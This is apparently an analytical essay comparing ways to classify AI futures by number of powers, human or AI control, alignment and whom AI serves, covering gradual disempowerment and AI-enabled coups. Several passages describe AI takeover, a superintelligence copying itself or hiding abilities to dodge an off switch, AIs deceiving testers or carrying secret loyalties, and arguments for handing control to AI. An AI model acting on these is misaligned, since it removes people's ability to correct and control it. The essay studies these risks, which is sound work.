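One power can also be supreme in a single region or domain. Suppose a government rules one continent, has closed its borders and faces equal rivals overseas. A dissident who can't leave would face many of the disadvantages of a singleton, but a diplomat trying to prevent an arms race would still have to deal with several powers. Similarly, an agency could control all advanced AI chips while national governments keep control of taxes, courts and schools. A planner therefore has to choose which decisions matter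 before classifying a scenario as having one dominant power or many.

Powers are also hard to count when they share values. If a dozen governments run copies of Agent-4, they look like a dozen powers, but the copies pursue the same goals and could act together. Bostrom would count a world as a singleton if all its advanced cultures had converged on the same values. That is reasonable if they all want the same outcome, but not if each wants the same thing for itself, since two equally greedy AIs have identical characters and strong reason to fight.

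### A matter of degree

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and summing the squares. The same method works for shares of capability. A single power with all the capability scores 1, and ten equal powers score 0.1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal powers that would be just as concentrated.

| Shares of capability | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equal powers |
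|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| 60%, and eight powers with 5% each | 0.380 | 2.6 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.905 | 1.1 |

The first score, for example, is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25². The third distribution is the closest to a singleton, and the other two have almost the same score. But in the first, the two smaller powers can match the largest by joining forces. In the second, the eight smaller powers together have only 40%, so the largest could defeat any coalition if capability alone decided the outcome.

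A power's share of resources often doesn't match its influence. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that it has far more than a twentieth of the South's political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul. A power with 5% of the resources might therefore hold out against one with 95% if defence was easy, and lose to one with 60% if it wasn't. On Takahashi's stricter test, a lead of 95% to 5%, or 19 to 1, could fall short while a lead of 100 to 1 might be decisive, even though the concentration score would rise only from 0.905 to 0.980.

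A 95% share of world output may also be harder to reach than it sounds. Assadi says that the industrial revolution took Britain's share from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain's rise means that its economy grew about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth from 15% would give a country about 76%.

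The score also depends on who counts as a separate power. The AI Futures Project's bargain scores 0.375 if its shares of space belong to three powers, 0.625 if Agent-4 and Deep-2 count as one because they are allies, and 1 if Consensus-1 is the only power that matters. None of these scores would change if Elara-3 were also misaligned, even though humanity would lose its share of space.

### Many AIs can leave humans out

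This last omission is also the main objection to classifying scenarios first by the number of powers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the central danger is for nearly all humans to lose power permanently, whether to one AI or to many. Humans compete with one another, and no single person or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans.

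Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be precarious if nearly all the most capable AI systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific and economic growth. Neither condition depends on how many systems there are, so knowing whether AI progress leads to one dominant system or several isn't enough to determine how dangerous it is.

The number of powers can still affect the danger. Suppose each developer has an independent 30% chance of aligning its AI. With three developers instead of one, the chance that at least one AI is aligned rises from 30% to 66%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 70% to 97%. The outcome then depends on whether the aligned AIs can restrain the others.

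In the AI Futures Project's scenario, aligned and misaligned AIs have different advantages. Aligned AIs can tell the truth about themselves and may have human support, while misaligned ones can break laws, act without permission and exploit any technology that favours attack. Adding developers therefore helps if defence is easy but could be disastrous if it isn't.

A typology should sort worlds first by the number of powers if its purpose is to show whether a world can still correct its mistakes or restrain competition. A government deciding whether to merge several AI projects needs to know this. The number of powers is a poor first distinction for someone who wants to know how people will live. Hanson's world of ems and Critch's production web both have many competing powers, but humans grow rich in Hanson's scenario and die out in Critch's.

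## Human control or AI control

Humans run neither Hanson's economy of ems nor Critch's production web. Many writers think whether humans stay in charge matters more than the number of powers, and would sort futures by that first. Humans can correct their mistakes while they are in charge, but after that the outcome depends on what the AIs do.

### Mowshowitz's five results

Zvi Mowshowitz puts control at the centre of a list of five results. He thinks one of them must occur, whether or not anyone builds AGI:

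1. The world permanently lacks AGI. Mowshowitz calls this the "Dune solution", after the novel *Dune*, in which humanity has banned thinking machines.
2. Humans keep control of AGI indefinitely and avoid catastrophe.
3. Humans keep control and cause a catastrophe.
4. Aligned AGIs take control, and the result is not catastrophic.
5. AGIs take control, and the result is catastrophic.

Three yes-or-no questions produce this list: whether AGI ever exists, whether humans keep control of it, and whether there is a catastrophe. Like Aaronson and Barak's tree, the list omits the later questions if AGI never exists. The "Dune solution" therefore covers a successful treaty, a police state, and a nuclear war that kills everyone before AGI arrives.

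Mowshowitz points out that people disagree about where many scenarios belong, and that this affects their estimates of p(doom). Suppose two forecasters give the five results the same probabilities: 10%, 30%, 10%, 20% and 30%. One is content with rule by aligned AIs and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, while the other considers any permanent loss of human control a catastrophe and puts it at 60%.

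He also asks which results could last, and expects a continuous pull towards AI control even if developers solve alignment. One reason is that if everybody has an AGI, somebody will set theirs free. People were already trying to "free" Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Another is competition. Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people who hand more decisions to AIs beat those who hand over fewer, and that each win leaves humans with less control.

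A small group of AGI owners could resist this pull more easily than millions could. Human control may therefore be stable only if few humans have it. If so, the number of powers again helps determine who ends up in charge.

### The table of alignment and control

Mowshowitz's list separates good AI rule from bad, but doesn't distinguish aligned from misaligned AI under human control. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden sort scenarios by both whether humans control the AI and whether it is aligned. The paper argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI.

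| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans in control** | AI promotes human flourishing, and people can direct it | AI sometimes acts against human interests, but people can correct it |
| **Humans not in control** | AI improves human welfare, but people can't change what it does | AI acts against human interests, and people can't stop it |

In one typology, the best outcome is aligned AI under human control, and the worst is misaligned AI outside human control. A misaligned AI under human control does some damage before people step in and modify it.

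The remaining cell contains an AI that nobody controls but that treats people well. Tegmark's protector god would belong here. Druzin and colleagues concede that humanity would lose much of its agency to a "digital overlord", but tentatively rank this cell second. Such an AI might leave most decisions to people if it considered running their own affairs part of their welfare. People would still not be in control in the table's sense, because the AI could take those decisions back.

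Whether this cell deserves second place depends on whether the cells are end states or stages. If they are end states, a benign AI is probably better than one that keeps causing harm and needing repair. If they are stages, the misaligned but controlled AI has an advantage because people may learn from its failures and move to the best cell, while only the benign AI can move humanity out of its cell.

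The ranking also assumes that people know whether their AI is aligned. Suppose developers are 90% confident that it is. The remaining 10% is a risk of repairable damage if they keep control, but of permanent catastrophe if they give it up. Druzin and colleagues describe alignment as a failsafe in case humans lose control, but control serves the same purpose if alignment fails.

### Is losing control itself the catastrophe?

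Some philosophers consider even the benign AI a disaster. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. In this tradition, people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. On this view, people would also be unfree under the AI, even if solving alignment had made it kind.

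A defender of AI rule could reply that an aligned AI has no such power, because its values prevent it from disregarding people's interests. A republican theorist would answer that nobody else could enforce this restraint. The two sides then disagree about whether an AI's own values can protect freedom as courts and elections do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to object to the loss of control. Even if people lived as well as they do now, they could no longer direct the economy's resources towards ends they had chosen, which the paper counts as an enormous loss of human potential.

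Tom Davidson argues the opposite in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He says humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better on all three counts. He compares human decision-making in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, and thinks refusing to hand over control to an aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

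Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* extends the argument to seizures of power. It says future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because current models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people. It also warns that training future models mainly for economic output could make them less nice.

Another reason for caution, according to the essay, is that people know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of humans. Suppose AI values score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 30, and human values score 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The average AI has better values than the average human, but any human or AI that seizes the world probably has unusually bad values. At two standard deviations below average, the human scores 30 and the AI scores 0.

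This caveat applies less to a voluntary handover. An AI doesn't show bad values by accepting power from people who have tested it, as it would by seizing power, although it could have deceived its testers.

Much of the dispute is about whether human control is valuable only as insurance against misaligned AI or also in itself. If it is only insurance, its value falls as evidence of alignment improves. Cutting the chance of hidden misalignment from 10% to 0.1% makes the insurance worth about a hundredth as much, while the harm from human mistakes stays the same, so at some point it makes sense to hand control to AI. For someone who values self-government in itself, better evidence of alignment removes only part of the objection to a handover.

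### How much control the hoped-for outcomes leave

People who work on AI safety also disagree about how much control humans should keep. The computer engineer Wei Dai described five "success stories" that he had heard from researchers over the years. He rated each on how autonomous the AI is, how hard the safety problems are, and how much depends on "human safety", which roughly means that people have good judgement and use their power well.

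| Success story | What the AI does | AI's autonomy | Safety difficulty | Reliance on human safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | Very high | Low |
| Pivotal Tool | Performs one decisive task, then waits for instructions | Low | Medium | High |
| Corrigible Contender | Acts on its users' current wishes while competing with other AIs | Medium | High | High |
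| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Cures diseases and solves other problems while the world limits more advanced AI | Low | Low | Medium |
| Research Assistant | Helps a leading project extend its lead | Low | Low | Medium |

Only the story in which humans give up control has low reliance on human safety. In the others, a well-behaved AI can still give people power faster than their moral judgement develops, or persuade them with wrong arguments.

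One critic objected that a pivotal tool shouldn't rely heavily on human safety, because careful developers would use it to prevent human safety problems. The reply was that this makes human failure less likely but leaves the plan just as dependent on humans. That is right, because the plan would still fail if they did.

The stories also require different conditions. The sovereign and the pivotal tool need a large lead over competing AIs. The contender needs no lead, but it would fall behind if it sacrificed performance for safety. The quality-of-life improver needs strong global coordination to stop anyone from building something more dangerous.

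Only some of these stories describe what happens afterwards. The research assistant and the quality-of-life improver give people time to find a more permanent solution. A pivotal tool might disable every rival AI project and leave people in control, but they would not have decided what to do with that control. The tool's owners would have a powerful, obedient AI that every government wanted, in a world they had just destabilised.

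### What control means

Control can mean legal authority or actual influence. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings with absolute power became figureheads. He sees a similar risk for humanity. A parliament could keep all its legal powers while AIs advised its members, drafted its laws and told them what the existing laws meant.

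The comparison is imperfect because British kings didn't give up their power without a fight. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688, so later kings had good reason to give way. The monarchy shows that a ruler can keep legal authority after losing influence, but it is weaker evidence that a ruler can lose influence peacefully.

Control can also mean the power to veto or the power to direct. An off switch is a veto. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, but Druzin and colleagues doubt that such measures would work on a superintelligence. It might copy itself across the internet, or hide its abilities until nobody could stop it. Even if the switch worked, turning off an AI that ran power grids, communications and banking might do too much damage for people to use their veto.

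A veto that is easy to use wouldn't give people the power to direct what AIs do. A council that can reject any plan but sees only the plans AIs draft could turn down bad ones for years without ever seeing the one it would have wanted. The founders of a locked-in constitution have the reverse problem, because they direct the distant future but can't stop what they started if they change their minds.

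"Human control" may also mean control by humanity as a whole or by a few people. In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, humans control the AI, but most of them may have no more say than they would under an independent AI.

Finally, people can feel in control when they aren't, as under Tegmark's protector god. Conversely, someone whose AI delegates manage her savings and political interests may feel that she decides nothing, although she can dismiss them at any time. Classifying these worlds by asking people whether they feel in charge would get both wrong.

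### Gradual disempowerment

In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, no AI needs to seize power, or even to want it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence in all three:

- **The economy.** Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most of them get their money by working. If AIs do the work, wages stop giving people a say in what the economy produces.
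- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lives on AI profits and has automated its police could be less responsive still.
- **Culture.** Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. An ideology that AIs spread among themselves could survive however much it harmed people.

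Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like success. Suppose humans receive all income at first, and their income then grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After 30 years their income has more than quadrupled, but it is less than 2% of the total. If AIs then outbid them for land and energy, relative disempowerment could become absolute.

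The obvious remedies can reduce the problem in one area while worsening it in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state as it stops depending on them. If the state protects citizens from manipulative AI culture, it gains power over what they read and believe.

This future is hard to place among Mowshowitz's five results because humans hold every office and no AGI takes over, yet people no longer affect what happens. It looks like both human control and AI control, and there may be no specific date when the first becomes the second.

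### The main reply

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. Wages may disappear, but some people will still own capital, and honest superhuman advisers can invest it for them. If AIs earn wages, competition may push them down to running costs, as among Hanson's ems, leaving the AIs nothing to save. If AIs do grow rich, governments can tax them. As long as humans have most of the money, their tastes will keep shaping culture.

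He also doubts that the people at the top could lose power by accident. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AIs are truthful, the AIs will tell them when their rivalry is about to disempower them, and the leaders are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technical alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

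Defenders of the original argument answer that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if she loses them. They add that culture shapes what consumers want, so money doesn't guarantee independent tastes. They also expect a government's AIs to be loyal to the institution rather than to the officials who nominally run it. Leaders may see the danger and accept it in return for a century of wealth and power before their AIs take over.

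The two sides partly mean different things by "alignment". An AI that does what its developer wants may help that developer win a race that everyone would prefer to stop, whereas one that served everyone's considered interests would try to end the race. Davidson's reply is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but he accepts that most might. His version is hardly reassuring for those people, although it calls for different remedies, such as spreading ownership and limiting what leaders can do with AI.

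*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for depicting a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes each harm worse, but none that holds it back. People respond to what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could similarly produce mass movements and major conflicts before AI was powerful enough to cause these itself.

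This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but Jedlička overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated security forces could make protest ineffective. Resistance would therefore have a better chance early on. That weakens another of Davidson's suggestions, to leave most of the work until the problem is easier to see.

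### Why counting scenarios shows nothing

Globaia's map of 26 futures sensibly separates human control from human wellbeing, so it can include worlds where people live well with little control and worlds where they have control but live badly. However, its single control axis combines legal authority, influence, vetoes and feelings, so a state whose elected leaders approve whatever their AIs propose could go at either end.

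Most of these futures involve surrendering control, but that doesn't show how likely humans are to surrender it. Readers can turn on a layer of the web page that adds eight routes to an AI takeover, bringing the total to 34. Treating every entry as equally likely would give those eight a combined probability of nearly a quarter, even though displaying them doesn't make a takeover more likely. Several of the eight routes could also lead to the same end state.

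The other lists show how arbitrary the count is. AIs are in control in two of Mowshowitz's five results, two of the four cells in Druzin and colleagues' table, six of Tegmark's twelve worlds, and one of Wei Dai's five success stories. Treating the entries in each list as equally likely would put the probability of AI control at 20%, 40% or 50%, depending on the list. The lists differ because they serve different purposes and divide the possibilities more or less finely.

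Suppose humans have a 60% chance of staying in control, and an author describes this future in one scenario. She divides the other 40% among ten kinds of AI rule, at 4% each. Humans lose control in ten of her eleven scenarios, or 91%, although they will probably keep it.

There are good reasons to write such lists. AI rulers can differ strikingly from one another, while worlds that humans run may seem too familiar to need several entries. Globaia also pairs its futures with stories they resemble, and a machine that takes over is more useful to a novelist than one that obeys. The number of scenarios of each kind could indicate likelihood if someone had drawn them at random in proportion to their probability, which would require knowing the probabilities first.

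## Whom an aligned superintelligence serves

An AI under human control could serve a dictator, a company's shareholders or everyone alive, so the same technical success could lead to a tyranny or a democracy. Some writers therefore divide "aligned" futures into several outcomes, according to whom the AI serves.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out a common definition of an aligned AI as one that satisfies, as far as possible, the preferences of its principal, or the combined preferences of its principals if it has several. Combining these preferences is the difficult part. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) points out that people disagree at every level of organisation above the individual, so an AI will struggle to align with "humans in general".

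### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned AI pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A socially aligned AI pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects.

They give two examples. Ted wants his software for screening job applicants to be fair, so he leaves out their race. The software infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so direct alignment has failed. Mark builds a system that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible. He learns that it is polarising the country and changes nothing. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. If Mark had cared about polarisation, the same software would have failed at direct alignment too.

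Mark's system imposes an externality, an effect on people who didn't agree to it and weren't compensated. Social alignment allows some externalities. For example, a company's AI may take customers from a rival, because most societies accept competition.

It does require society to have preferences that an AI could follow. Suppose Ann ranks three plans A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cat ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a circular ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining such rankings either copies one person's ranking or breaks some mild condition of reasonableness.

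Korinek and Balwit's solution is a partial ordering, in which the AI follows society's ranking where people broadly agree, and elsewhere society leaves the choice open or settles it through politics. Larger groups agree on less, and humanity as a whole may agree on little more than avoiding extinction, keeping humans involved in the gravest military decisions, and giving workers something to live on if AI replaces them all. An AI that serves a larger group therefore protects more people but has fewer instructions to follow.

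### One person, a company or a government

If a superintelligence serves one person, everyone else lives on the terms that person sets. The best defence is that he might be good, and Korinek and Balwit accept that a perfect altruist's AI would, in theory, be socially aligned. But if he misjudged what people wanted, or if they changed their minds, he would become a dictator whom nobody could correct. A small ruling group would pose much the same danger. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that if a few people choose the AIs' goals, they could make all the important decisions about the future.

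If a superintelligence serves a company, most people are customers and the profits go to shareholders. The need to please customers, obey the law and keep up with rivals restrains the company only while other people have power. Customers without wages have little to spend, and a company whose AI outclasses the state's can choose which laws to obey. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, add that capital income has always been more unequal than wage income. AI that replaces workers would therefore probably widen the gap between rich and poor.

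A government's AI would serve the state and, ideally, its citizens. Governments have legal authority, and voters can remove the elected ones. Foreigners have no vote, so they would depend on the leading state's generosity, which might cost it very little. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent life. The main danger is that the people running the state turn its AI against the citizens.

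### Every user

Developers could instead give each user an AI that follows that user's wishes. Everybody would have a capable agent to earn, negotiate and argue for them, and no central authority would choose their values. One reason to spread power this widely, according to Bostrom and colleagues, is that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

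Users' wishes may conflict with other people's interests, as when somebody asks for help in harming a neighbour. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) argues that telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when its actions affect several parties. Users with more computing power would also have stronger agents. Duvenaud warned in his interview for 80,000 Hours that competition even between equal agents could lead to something nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

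### Everyone alive

If the AI serves all living humans, somebody has to decide which principles it follows. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that these should be fair rather than true. Even a person who had discovered the true morality couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful AI would force it on them. He considers three fair ways to choose:

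- **Find what people already agree on.** Human rights have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The right not to be harmed has wide support but doesn't tell an AI what to aim for. Rights to food or healthcare do, but fewer people accept them.
- **Ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were.** The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks people would want safe AI and probably some human control, and might insist that the worst-off benefit most.
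- **Debate and vote.** This gives the principles legitimacy, but people must first settle whether individuals or states vote, and majorities can still go round in circles.

People would live under something like a bill of rights, a worldwide welfare state or a global parliament, depending on the method. The main danger is that these systems would build in the moral mistakes of their time, as earlier majorities would have done with slavery. Votes and consent would also mean little if AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that in such a world a person's consent might count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own.

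They also give a reason to share the gains with everyone, whoever the principal is. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. For 5% of world output to pay everyone in the 2018 population $40,000 a year, output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices between countries. That is about six doublings, which would take two centuries at the past century's rate of growth per person but perhaps a few years with advanced AI.

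At that level of wealth, the difference between a ruler who gives away 10% and one who gives away 1% matters much less than the difference between 1% and nothing. Bostrom and colleagues call the minimum they hope for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It is a good safeguard against poverty, and even a dictator might provide it. But receiving $40,000 a year would not make the girl a principal, because the ruler could stop the payments at any time.

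### All sentient beings, or humanity on reflection

An AI could also serve every being that can feel, including animals and any conscious machines. Factory farms would close, and the AI might look after wild animals too. Supporters argue that suffering matters whoever experiences it. But humans would be a small minority, and an AI that merely added up welfare might sacrifice them for the rest. Animals also can't state their principles, so humans or the AI would have to interpret their interests.

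*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a more abstract principal, humanity as it would be after better thinking. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would work out what living humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would then act only to the extent that most of these idealised people would want the same things.

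This approach is attractive because it counts everyone alive without making their present mistakes permanent. One objection is that idealised people might still disagree, leaving the AI with little to do. Another is that nobody could check its answer. If the AI overruled a woman's actual wishes in favour of those she would supposedly have after a million years of thought, it might seem to her little different from the mistaken altruist described by Korinek and Balwit.

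It is also hard to say what kind of world would result. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and admitted that he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. In a 2004 message, he wrote that the collective volition might choose to change its own workings, or to write something other than a friendly AI. A typology can list this principal, but it can't describe the world that follows unless we know what the idealised people would choose.

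### AI-enabled coups

A small group could push aside any of these wider principals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that once AI can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a ruler's orders, the ruler needs only the AI's obedience.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 accomplices, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If a loyal AI lets the coup succeed with only ten accomplices, that chance rises to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real accomplices influence one another, but they show how much protection comes from the number of people involved.

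Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey him rather than the law. A company's leaders could train a secret loyalty into AIs that the army later uses, and those AIs might pass it on to the systems they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI good enough to plan a coup, hack opponents and design new weapons.

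Better alignment can make such a plot easier, because the AI does what the plotters want. The argument shows convincingly that obedience isn't enough for safety. It is weaker as a forecast, because a parliament or rival company with comparable AI loyal to it could resist.

Developers could also train AIs to refuse to help with a coup. They would then have to decide which orders count as illegitimate, and the AI could refuse an elected president by mistake. Independent audits and strong security involve less of a trade-off, because they make it harder for a person or a misaligned AI to tamper with a system. Merging all AI projects into one might make alignment easier, but plotters would then need to capture only one project.

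### Takeover by people or by AI

Whether developers should fear human plotters more than misaligned AI depends partly on which takeover would be worse. In a Forethought essay comparing the values of humans and AIs, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

Davidson argues against human rulers partly because the people who would seize power are likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. A human might torture people out of revenge or sadism, which he considers less likely in an AI. A human is also more likely to make enormous mistakes, for example in responding to threats, although taking an AI's advice could prevent them. However, some rulers are cruel mainly to gain or keep power, so a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth might behave better than his past suggests.

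An AI takeover would mean that alignment had failed somewhere. Davidson thinks it would mainly be evidence that training hadn't made the AI accept human control, and weaker evidence about whether the AI cared about people. But he also warns about training AI for economic output, which rewards steady progress and efficient use of resources. An AI driven to pursue these might use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

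Readers of Forethought's essay made the strong reply that an AI is much more likely than a human to cause extinction if it seizes power. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter, such as love or submission, has to come from other people. As long as humans survive, even a terrible regime might eventually end.

Another reader answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. In this reader's view, Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone at will, and a dictator might also prefer AI companions funnier and friendlier than any human.

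The best reason to prefer a human ruler is that the world might recover from his rule. Recovery is less likely if he can use AI to make his regime permanent, but he could still change his mind, whereas extinction is irreversible.

The rest of the dispute depends largely on what fraction of AIs that seize power would care about people, which is unknown. Suppose extinction scores 0, a human dictatorship 20, rule by an AI that seized power but cares about people 60, and the best possible future 100. If every other AI takeover ends in extinction, AI takeover is better on average than human dictatorship only if more than a third of the AIs that seize power care about people. Davidson expects AIs to learn goals that humans recognise and mostly approve of. His critics point out that trained systems have often learned goals their developers never intended. Neither side has evidence from an AI able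 to take over the world, so confidence in either view is premature.

Even someone who thinks an AI takeover would be ten times worse than a human coup shouldn't welcome a coup as a way to prevent one. The plotters would have to trust their AI with great power while keeping most humans from supervising it, which would give a misaligned system an ideal opportunity to seize power itself. If the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would suggest alignment had been working fairly well, so the coup would probably have prevented a decent future rather than an AI takeover.

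### Splitting the 60%

Suppose two forecasters both give alignment a 60% chance of success. They agree on how good each possible aligned world would be, and both score failure as 0. They disagree only about whom an aligned superintelligence would serve, because one expects power to be distributed broadly and the other expects it to be distributed narrowly.

| Outcome | Value | Probability (broad) | Expected value (broad) | Probability (narrow) | Expected value (narrow) |
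|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with one ruler | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 30% | 6.0 |
| Aligned with one government | 50 | 15% | 7.5 | 20% | 10.0 |
| Aligned with everyone alive | 80 | 30% | 24.0 | 8% | 6.4 |
| Aligned with humanity on reflection | 90 | 10% | 9.0 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Not aligned | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **41.5** | **100%** | **24.2** |

Dividing each total by 0.6 gives the average value of the future if alignment succeeds, which is about 69 for the first forecaster and 40 for the second. The two forecasters would give the same answer if surveyed only on whether alignment would succeed.

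The second forecaster should care a lot about who the principal is. Raising the chance of alignment from 60% to 80%, with the same mix of principals, would add about 8 points to her total. Moving 20 percentage points from the ruler to everyone alive would add 12. Even if alignment were certain, the narrow mix would be worth about 40 points, slightly less than the broad mix with a 60% chance of alignment.

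The result depends heavily on how bad the ruler's world might be. If it were worse than extinction and scored −50, the broad total would fall only to 38.0, but the narrow one to 3.2. If it scored below about −61, successful alignment would be worse on average than failure by the second forecaster's estimates.

The scores also depend on who gives them. A citizen of the leading country might give its government's world 80, while a foreigner gives it 20. With the narrow mix, the citizen's total would be 30.2 and the foreigner's 18.2, although they expect the same events.

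### Changing minds and bargains

The table treats each principal as fixed, but a principal can lose office or change her mind. An AI that counts as "aligned with the president" on the first day could be loyal to the office, to the president herself, or to the values she held when her engineers switched it on. If she loses an election, an AI loyal to the office serves her successor, while one loyal to her may help her stay in power. If she changes her mind, an AI loyal to her original values may resist her.

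The AI may also cause the change. A persuasive adviser could gradually turn its principal into someone easier to satisfy. It would match her wishes perfectly at every stage, yet she might have been horrified at the start to learn what she would end up wanting. Whether this counts as alignment depends on which influences on a person's values are legitimate, and specifying whom the AI serves doesn't settle that.

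Several principals may also bargain with each other, and the result may not resemble the world any of them would have chosen alone. Wealth makes agreement easier when their wishes compete mainly for resources. If one government wants to fill the galaxy with cities and another wants to keep 1% of it wild, both can have nearly everything they want. But if each wants the other's religion banned everywhere, they can't both be satisfied, however wealthy they are.

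## Whether the axes are independent and well defined

The number of powers, who is in control, whether the AI is aligned and whom it serves all matter a great deal, but important questions can still make poor axes if the answer to one largely settles the answer to another. Suppose the café owner crosses "Will the hospital move away?" with "Will lunchtime trade fall?" Both questions matter to her, but if the hospital goes, lunchtime trade will almost certainly fall, and if it stays, trade will probably hold up. Two of her four futures are therefore very unlikely, and she would have learned nearly as much from one question.

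### Five tests for an axis

A sound axis passes five tests:

- **Clear threshold.** Two people who read the same description of a future should put it on the same side, as CFG's definition of a clear front-runner allows.
- **Real uncertainty.** If nearly everyone expects the same answer, half of the cells have very little probability to share.
- **Large effect.** The answer should change what the user of the scenarios would do.
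- **No built-in verdict.** An axis that runs from "wise government" to "foolish government" settles how good each world is before anyone has described it.
- **Independence.** Learning the answer on one axis should reveal little about the answer on another.

Hardly any axis passes all five tests. The answer to a question with a large effect on the future will probably affect the answers to other such questions, so planners usually have to accept some dependence between axes to get useful ones.

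The table applies the tests to the main candidates. Polarity is the question of whether the world has one power or many.

| Axis | Clear threshold? | Real uncertainty? | Large effect? | No built-in verdict? | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Partly: alliances are hard to count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: competition affects control |
| Control | No, until someone picks one meaning | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No: it depends on alignment |
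| Alignment | Partly: it needs a named principal | Yes | Yes | Only if a tyrant's loyal AI counts as aligned | No: it affects control |
| Principal | Partly: principals can change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it has no answer if alignment fails |
| Overall goodness | No: each person sets the scale | Yes | Yes | No | No: it follows from the other answers |

Polarity has the fewest problems of the axes, and planners can clarify its threshold by specifying which decisions an actor must control to count as a power. They can make the control axis more precise in a similar way, for example by asking whether people could still reverse the AIs' decisions within a year. They can improve the principal axis by asking whom the developers intend the AI to serve, because that question has an answer even when alignment fails.

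Overall goodness can't be made into a usable axis, because it summarises the results of the other answers. This is harmless in a survey, but in a scenario exercise, participants should rate overall goodness only after the worlds are finished.

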